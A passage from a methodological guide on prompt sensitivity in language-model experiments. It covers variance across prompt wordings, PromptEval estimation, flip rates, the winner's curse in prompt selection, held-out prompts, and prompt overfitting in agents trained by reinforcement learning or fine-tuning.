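Running 400 prompts once each gives the smallest error in the table, but someone has to write and check all 400. If preparing a prompt costs as much as *c* runs, the best number of runs per prompt is √(*c* *σ*ᵥᵥ²/*σ*ᵦ²). In this example, ten runs per prompt is about right when *c* is 11.

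Measuring prompt sensitivity also requires repeated runs of each prompt, though repeats don't remove chance completely. With ten runs per prompt, the variance between the observed choice rates would be 0.0225 + 0.21/10 = 0.0435, where the second term is run-to-run variation. The prompts would appear to have a standard deviation of 0.21 instead of 0.15, so the experimenter has to subtract that term from the variance.

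The baseline agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt depends heavily on temperature. When Subasic and colleagues ran the same grading prompts five times at a temperature near 0, agreement between runs was 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.39, about as low as the agreement between different wordings at the lower temperature.

A handful of prompts gives only a rough estimate of how much choice rates vary with wording. If the effects of wording are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five prompts, and from 0.8 to 1.3 times with 40, even if each prompt's choice rate is known exactly. These intervals assume that the prompts are independent draws from all reasonable wordings, but 40 paraphrases generated by one model in a single request are probably more alike than independent draws would be.

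Sampling wordings is useful in factorial experiments too. With a half fraction and one wording per combination, each of the 16 prompts gets 25 of the 400 runs. If the wordings are written independently, the standard error of one factor's effect is then 8.8 points. Using five wordings per combination, with five runs of each, reduces the standard error to 5.7 points with the same 400 runs. The experimenter can also be more confident that an effect comes from the factor and not from one unusual wording.

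In a sequential task with 100 rounds per game, the 400 runs require 40,000 calls to the model. The rounds can't be counted as extra runs, because what happens early in a game affects the later rounds.

### Start with a pilot

The best allocation depends on variances that the experimenter doesn't know in advance. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses everything likely to vary, followed by a calculation of which additions would reduce the error most. Most studies use several decision problems, and the formula then has more terms. For *J* problems, each run *N* times with each of *P* prompts,

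Var(average) = *σ*²(problem)/*J* + *σ*²(prompt)/*P* + *σ*²(problem × prompt)/(*JP*) + *σ*²(run)/(*JPN*)

The problem × prompt term covers wordings that raise the rate of a choice in some problems and lower it in others.

The pilot can show that prompts are not the main concern. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance in the average score and prompt wording for under 3%. The best plan was to use every available question before adding prompts. With large budgets, this halved the error compared with using a single prompt. Running every question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the best plan.

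The share of variance due to prompts also depends on what the experiment measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original models' ideas were, and repeated sampling accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Some of those prompts went well beyond rewording by assigning a persona or restricting the format. *Introducing HALC* (2025) ran 100 prompts up to 50 times each on a text-labelling task and found that the more accurate prompts also gave results that varied less between runs. A single figure for run-to-run variance can therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

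### PromptEval: estimating 100 prompts for the price of two

Testing 100 templates on every question in a benchmark takes 100 times as many model runs as testing one. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which tests only a small share of the template-question pairs and estimates the results for the rest.

Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *j* correctly with template *i*, and 0 otherwise. The method aims to find each template's accuracy over all *J* questions, *S*ᵢ = (1/*J*) Σⱼ *Y*ᵢⱼ, and the distribution of these accuracies across templates. It has four steps.

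1. **Choose the cells to run.** The software picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then a question with the fewest answers that this template hasn't yet had. Every template and every question therefore gets about the same number of answers. With 100 templates, 250 questions and 500 answers, each template gets five questions and each question gets two templates.

2. **Fit a model that links templates and questions.** It gives each template a quality *θ*ᵢ and each question a difficulty *β*ⱼ:

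   P(*Y*ᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)))

A template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 2. Every answer helps to estimate both a template and a question, so the estimate for a template with few answers also draws on answers from other templates. In the stronger versions of the method, a template's quality, *θ*ᵢ, depends on features such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, so answers from one template also help to estimate the quality of similar ones.

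3. **Fill in the grid.** The estimated accuracy of a template combines its actual answers with predicted probabilities for the questions it hasn't had. If it answered four of its five questions correctly and the model predicts an average of 70% on the other 245, the estimate is (4 + 171.5)/250, or 70.2%.

4. **Read off the quantiles.** The software sorts the 100 estimates. The median describes a typical template, and the 5% quantile a poor one.

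On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated performance quantiles across 100 templates with as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. It did much better than averaging each template's few observed answers. The extremes of the distribution usually needed more answers than the middle. With only 20 templates, its advantage over averaging shrank because there was less information to share between templates.

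The model assumes that a better template helps on every question. It can't represent a template that helps with arithmetic but hurts with history, an effect captured by the problem × prompt term in the variance formula. The user also has to supply the templates, and Maia Polo and colleagues call choosing them the key remaining difficulty.

### When no answer is correct

PromptEval can work for some decision tasks if *Y*ᵢⱼ records a choice instead of a correct answer. In a set of gambles, *Y*ᵢⱼ could be 1 whenever the model takes the certain option. Then *θ*ᵢ measures how strongly a template encourages caution, and *β*ⱼ measures how unattractive the certain option is in gamble *j*. PromptEval then estimates the distribution of caution rates across templates.

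This only works when one option has the same meaning in every problem. Among unrelated moral dilemmas, option A might be to keep a promise in one and to report a colleague in another, so the rate of choosing A is meaningless. The experimenter could instead code the options by a shared feature, such as whether an option breaks a rule, or analyse each dilemma separately. With only one dilemma, the experimenter has to run every prompt because there are no other questions to borrow information from.

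Step 3 also has to change if the model samples its answers. PromptEval treats each observed answer as final, but a model that takes the certain option 60% of the time will often answer differently when asked again. The estimate should use the predicted probability for every cell, including those already run. When the answer is an amount of money, such as a price in the St. Petersburg game, the simplest solution is to record whether it exceeds a fixed threshold.

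A flip rate needs neither a correct answer nor a shared meaning. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, compute it for each problem *i* as the share of *K* paraphrases that change the answer *ŷ* given under the base prompt:

flip rateᵢ = (1/*K*) Σₖ **1**[*ŷ*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ *ŷ*ᵢ⁽⁰⁾]

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that more accurate prompts were not necessarily more stable, so accuracy can't replace this measure even when correct answers exist. The measured value also depends on which wording is the base.

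### Which summary to report

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product can look at the model's best accuracy across prompts, provided that new questions confirm it. Someone comparing models in general should use the average. For a service where users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

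combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B's accuracy was 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged 0.17 across prompts. The combined score multiplies the best accuracy by one minus the gap between these two figures, which gives 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. LLaMA-based models, including Vicuna, matched another family on best accuracy but did worse on average because they scored close to zero on many paraphrases.

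Calling a prompt "best" in a decision task requires a standard of good play. Without one, the prompt with the highest rate of cautious choices is only the most extreme. Other measures also apply to decision tasks, with some changes.

| Measure | Meaning in a decision task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice rate | How often the model picks an option across the sampled prompts | Hides disagreement between prompts |
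| Standard deviation between prompts | How far a typical prompt departs from the mean | Includes run-to-run noise unless the experimenter subtracts it |
| 5% and 95% quantiles | The range that covers most prompts | Needs many prompts |
| Lowest and highest rate | The most extreme prompts found | Widens as the number of prompts grows |
| Flip rate | How often a rewording changes the choice | Needs a same-prompt baseline |

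The lowest and highest choice rates are hard to compare between studies because the gap between them tends to grow with the number of prompts. If prompts' true choice rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap is about 15 points with 10 prompts and 25 points with 100. Noise widens the gap further. With 40 prompts run ten times each, a model that takes the $50 with a probability of 60% under every wording will typically show rates from about 30% to 90%. The gap between fixed quantiles doesn't systematically widen as the number of prompts grows, though noise affects it too.

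A model's average score can stay almost the same across prompt wordings while its results on individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of questions, always taking the most likely output. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points under paraphrase, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across its paraphrases. They therefore also report the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one wording and the share it gets right under all of them. For decision tasks, the equivalent of the second measure is the share of problems where the model makes the same choice under every wording. This share falls as the number of wordings rises.

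An average choice rate also depends on the mix of prompts. In a factorial experiment, half the prompts ask for reasoning and half don't, because an even split is statistically convenient. If only a tenth of real users ask for reasoning, the experiment's average may be far from the rate real users would see. Reporting separate choice rates for prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that don't lets readers weight the rates to match their own mix.

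## Why does testing many prompts guard against overfitting?

Prompt overfitting occurs when a result holds for the prompts used but fails on other reasonable ones. A result from a single prompt may apply only to that prompt, and an average over several prompts describes the prompts that were included. Overfitting can affect a conclusion about a model, a prompt chosen for its results, or a model trained on only a few forms of prompt.

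| What overfits | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion | "This model avoids gambles", based on one wording | Other wordings |
| A chosen prompt | The best of 32 prompts after ten games each | New games, then new wordings of the same prompt |
| A trained model | An agent trained on one layout | Layouts absent from its training |

### Conclusions from a single prompt

A study that uses one prompt samples only one of the prompts people might reasonably use, no matter how many times it runs that prompt. Suppose a model takes the certain $50 in 30% of runs under half of all reasonable wordings and in 70% under the other half. A study with one wording will report about 30% or 70%, both far from the true average of 50%. If a study draws ten wordings at random, the chance that all ten come from the same half is only 0.2%.

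Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied their prompts because they wanted findings that didn't overfit to one design. They describe the space of possible prompt designs as "essentially infinitely large".

One prompt is enough to show that a model can explore, as long as the model does so reliably and the exploration isn't already worked out in the prompt. But to show that a model can't explore, researchers have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and failure with one is weak evidence about the others.

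Suppose a researcher draws *n* prompts at random and none of them works. If a share *p* of all reasonable prompts would work, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, the largest share that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 failed prompts, as many as one in ten reasonable prompts might still work, and a user needs to find only one of them. But the 30 failures are strong evidence for the weaker claim that the model usually fails.

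Drawing prompts at random is also an inefficient way to test what a model can do, because most of them will be ordinary. Failing to find a working prompt after a hard search is better evidence that the model can't do the task, but few studies search that hard. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) compares prompts to the settings that engineers tune before training a model. The researchers adjusted their prompts by hand until the agents functioned as intended. They say that they don't claim the prompts are optimal, and that better ones might improve any of the agents they tested. When a study compares methods, the agent that loses may therefore simply have had a less polished prompt.

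### The best of many prompts

Trying many prompts creates a different problem if the researcher then picks the best one. Suppose that every configuration of a bandit game truly fails in 30% of games. A given configuration gets through ten games without a failure with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Among *K* independent configurations, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

1 − (1 − 0.028)ᴷ

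| Configurations tried | At least one perfect in 10 games | Average failure rate of the best one in 10 games | At least one perfect in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 30% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 25% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 60% | 4% | 2.5% |

If 32 configurations are equally bad, the one that scores best will appear to fail in only 4% of games on average. Doubling the number of games per configuration makes a perfect record by luck much less likely, but takes twice as much compute.

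Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It arises because the researcher uses the same data to choose the prompt and to report how well it works. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it can occur even if the model has learned nothing from the test.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the best of *K* candidates is overrated:

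overstatement = (1 − *h*²) *σ* *κ*ₖ

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and *h*² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences. *κ*ₖ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *K* scores typically exceeds the average, about 1.5 for ten candidates. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that no error affects all candidates alike. If ten prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and half the variance is noise, the best prompt will typically score 15 points above average, and about 8 of those points will be luck.

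Editing one prompt repeatedly has the same effect if the author keeps every change that raises the score. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by 1 point, and the noise in measuring its effect has a standard deviation of 1 point. About 16% of such changes will appear to help, by half a point on average. The author will keep these changes even though they make the prompt worse.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured this kind of luck in software that searches for good prompts automatically. In each of 12 searches for a prompt that detects toxic comments in several languages, the software tried between 5 and 17 candidates and returned one. The candidate that did best on the test data scored 0.021 higher than the returned prompt, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then picked the best candidate using half of the test data and scored it on the other half, repeating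 this over 200 random splits. Its advantage fell to −0.001, so the software had not discarded a better prompt.

PromptEval, which estimates the performance of many prompts from few answers, doesn't remove the winner's curse. It estimates how a fixed set of prompts performs, not how a prompt picked after a search will do on new data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that PromptEval's estimates for tuned prompts were too low when it had few answers and approached the winning prompt's inflated score when it had many. A method based on held-out data was off by less than 0.1 percentage points.

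### Fresh runs and held-out prompts

The simplest remedy is to rerun the winning prompt and report only the new runs. A prompt that truly fails 30% of the time has a 0.08% chance of getting through 20 new games without a failure. With the successful bandit prompt, about 1 in 40 later games failed. That result would have a probability of about 0.001% if the prompt's true failure rate were 30%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its success.

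Rerunning a prompt tests whether its result was luck, but not whether the result holds for other wordings. A prompt may work every time because of one unusual phrase, and stop working when someone replaces that phrase with a synonym. More reruns can't detect this, because every run contains the phrase. A researcher who wants to claim that a result holds across wordings needs to test several wordings.

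| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| This exact prompt works in this game | New runs of the same prompt |
| This exact prompt works in similar games | The same prompt with other numbers of buttons and other chances of paying |
| A hint, a summary and a request for reasoning help a model explore | New wordings of all three, with and without each one |

The new wordings in the last row are held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing the winner. A researcher could write 40 wordings in advance, set 20 aside at random, and use the others to work out which ingredients help. The researcher would then test the result once on the 20 held-out prompts. If a model wrote the wordings in batches, each batch should go entirely into one group, or near-copies of the tuning prompts will end up in the test.

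A held-out set can't reliably detect overfitting once its results influence the prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on prompt optimisation, accuracy was 95.3% when the researchers deliberately included test examples in the feedback used to tune the prompt, and 73.4% when they withheld them.

Testing on held-out examples doesn't replace testing on held-out prompts or new tasks. *TextReg* (2026) describes how an optimised prompt can keep working on new examples from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Such prompts often grow longer during optimisation as they accumulate narrow instructions that suit particular examples. In the button game, an instruction to try every button exactly four times might work well with five buttons and 100 presses, but with 50 buttons it would require 200 presses.

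### Agents trained on one prompt form

Training that changes the model itself can also cause overfitting. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "prompt overfitting" in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. Under their definition, a model trained on one prompt form overfits if it earns significantly more reward with that form than with another that contains the same information.

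They used two text games. In one, the player navigates a grid from descriptions such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left". In the other, the player tidies a house by choosing from a list of actions, such as taking a clean mug from the dining table. The researchers wrote each situation in four forms:

| Form | Layout |
|---|---|
| Original | Possible actions, goal, observation and inventory, separated by line breaks |
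| Reordered | Similar sections in a different order |
| Tagged | Sections between opening and closing tags, as in a web page's code |
| Prose | One continuous paragraph |

The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) several language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays repeatedly and training makes rewarded actions more likely. The models are old and small by current standards. The largest, Llama 7B, was trained only on the original form and played only the tidying game. The table shows the success rates of the two largest models.

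| Model | Original | Reordered | Tagged | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |

Llama did worst with the reordered form and Flan-T5 with prose. Testing Flan-T5 only on the reordered form would have shown a 4-point drop and missed the 19-point drop with prose. A smaller Flan-T5 model alternated between two actions four times when given the tagged form before completing the task.

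Even so, most of what the models learned carried over. Before training, the smallest Flan-T5 succeeded in an average of 28% of tidying games across the four prompt forms. After training on the original form alone, it averaged 80%. Even if it won every game with the original form, it must have averaged at least 73% with the other three.

Aissi and colleagues tried two remedies on three models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The first was to train on all four forms. The second, a contrastive method, let the model play with the original form only but added a penalty that is low when the model's internal representations are similar for two forms of the same situation and dissimilar for different situations. Without this penalty, the representations mostly reflected the layout. Two different situations in the same form had a similarity of about 0.99, whereas the same situation in two forms had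 one between 0.37 and 0.55. The contrastive method raised the similarity across forms to between 0.81 and 0.94.

In the tidying game, both remedies removed the significant differences between the four forms. A fifth form, with new section names, a new order and an extra label, is a better test because neither remedy had used it.

| Model and remedy | Average on the four forms | New form |
|---|---|---|
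| Flan-T5 78M, trained on four forms | 88% | 77% |
| Flan-T5 78M, contrastive | 94% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M, trained on four forms | 87% | 80% |
| Flan-T5 780M, contrastive | 89% | 86% |

GPT-Neo 1.3B also did better on the new form with the contrastive method (76%) than after training on four forms (66%). Training on four forms therefore left a gap that the contrastive method nearly closed.

However, the fifth form is only one test case. The comparison also leaves out models trained on the original form alone, so it can't show how much either remedy improved on ordinary training. In the navigation game, the contrastive method did slightly worse than training on four forms for Flan-T5 780M (82% against 85%). The researchers didn't try either remedy on Llama 7B, because training large models was too expensive, so we don't know whether either would have eliminated its drop from 90%.

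### Do the results hold for newer models?

Later studies found even larger drops in agents trained on recorded examples of successful play. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed these agents' actions but kept the descriptions of what each action does. On a simulated shopping site, a 14-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms and to 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols.

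In a household game, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 with the original action names but lowered its average from 49.5 to 37 with renamed actions. In many of the other environments, the trained models stayed ahead after renaming. Scores can also drop sharply without this kind of training. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had not trained, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 on the shopping site when symbols replaced the names.

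How well a model performs after a prompt change also depends on the kind of change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, one on examples and the other by reinforcement learning. Both performed well after simple format changes, but when tool names were random or misleading, the version trained on examples did much worse than the other.

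Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that training on one prompt can even reduce a model's sensitivity to how instructions are worded. Choi trained three sizes of Qwen3 to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tested them with ten unseen paraphrases. The standard deviation of scores across the paraphrases fell by 67% to 71% for the smallest model and by 54% to 57% for the middle one. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was already fairly steady, and its sensitivity did not change reliably.

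These results don't contradict those of Aissi and colleagues. Choi reworded an instruction but kept the answer labels, which is a milder change than rearranging the whole prompt. Choi also measured the spread among unseen paraphrases rather than the gap between them and the training instruction. If all ten paraphrases scored 5 points lower than the training instruction, the spread would still be zero.

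Training on more prompt forms generally helps, but with diminishing returns. *PAFT* (2025) found that models trained on fixed prompts did poorly on unseen ones, and proposed drawing prompts at random from a varied set during training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compared training on one, two, three and about six templates per dataset. Both the average score and the score on the worst template mostly rose with the number of templates, and the early additions helped most. But for one small model, training on three templates gave lower scores than training on two, probably because the third template was poor.

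In the same study, contrastive training and a method that penalised inconsistent answers rarely beat simply training on all the templates shuffled together, across four models and 11 unseen tasks. The contrastive method differs from the one Aissi and colleagues used, so this isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that their result may not extend to other models and tasks.

In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) tested a newer consistency method on agents that choose among software tools. The method shows the model equivalent sets of tools under different names and penalises it for choosing differently. The table gives accuracy on kinds of change that the model did not see in training.

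| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, typos and decoy tools | Qwen2.5-3B, all changes | Qwen3.5-4B, typos and decoy tools | Qwen3.5-4B, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interface | 71.6% | 40.6% | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| Several interfaces | 71.5% | 54.2% | 84.1% | 79.7% |
| Several, with consistency penalty | 72.2% | 56.1% | 84.5% | 80.7% |

Training on several interfaces helped overall, and the consistency penalty added another 1 or 2 points. Neither made much difference on tests with typos and decoys, where the right tool stayed the same. The gains came from tests that added a cheaper or faster tool and counted it as the right choice. In some of these, the user stated no preference for low cost or speed, so an agent that kept using the familiar tool was arguably not making a mistake. Part of the gain for Qwen2.5-3B came from replacing tool names with neutral ones, which raised its overall accuracy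 to 49.5% even after training on only one interface.

### What many prompts can still miss

A large number of prompts doesn't guarantee wide coverage, because paraphrases from one model may all push choices in the same direction. When the effects of any two wordings have a correlation *ρ*, *n* wordings are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.2, 40 paraphrases are worth about 4.5, and no number of further paraphrases from the same source can bring the total above 5. Ten wordings by ten different people may therefore cover more than 100 from a single request to a model.

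Testing many prompts doesn't reveal the effect of a feature they all share. If all 40 wordings list the certain $50 first, their average includes the full effect of that position, and the results will look consistent. Tajdini and colleagues found a similar problem when they left out the training step that shuffled the tools. Their agent was right 70.8% of the time if the correct tool came first and 16.5% of the time if its costlier equivalent did. Because the training varied the tools' names but not their order, the agent had learned to rely on the order.

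Even with wide coverage, an average still depends on the mix of prompts, so the researcher has to specify whose prompts it should represent.

Rare bad prompts are easy to miss. If 1% of reasonable prompts make a model fail, a random sample of 40 will include none of them 67% of the time. By the 3/*n* bound, if none of 40 prompts causes a failure, up to about 7% of reasonable prompts might still do so. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures. The calculation assumes independent draws, so 300 similar paraphrases would be much weaker evidence.

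It also assumes that the researcher classifies every prompt correctly. A prompt that causes a failure in 30% of games will pass a single game 70% of the time. With one game per prompt, seeing no failures puts an upper limit on the overall failure rate across prompts and games, but not on the share of bad prompts. An overall rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails occasionally or that one prompt in 100 always fails. Deliberately searching for bad prompts finds them much faster than random sampling does, but it doesn't measure how common they are.
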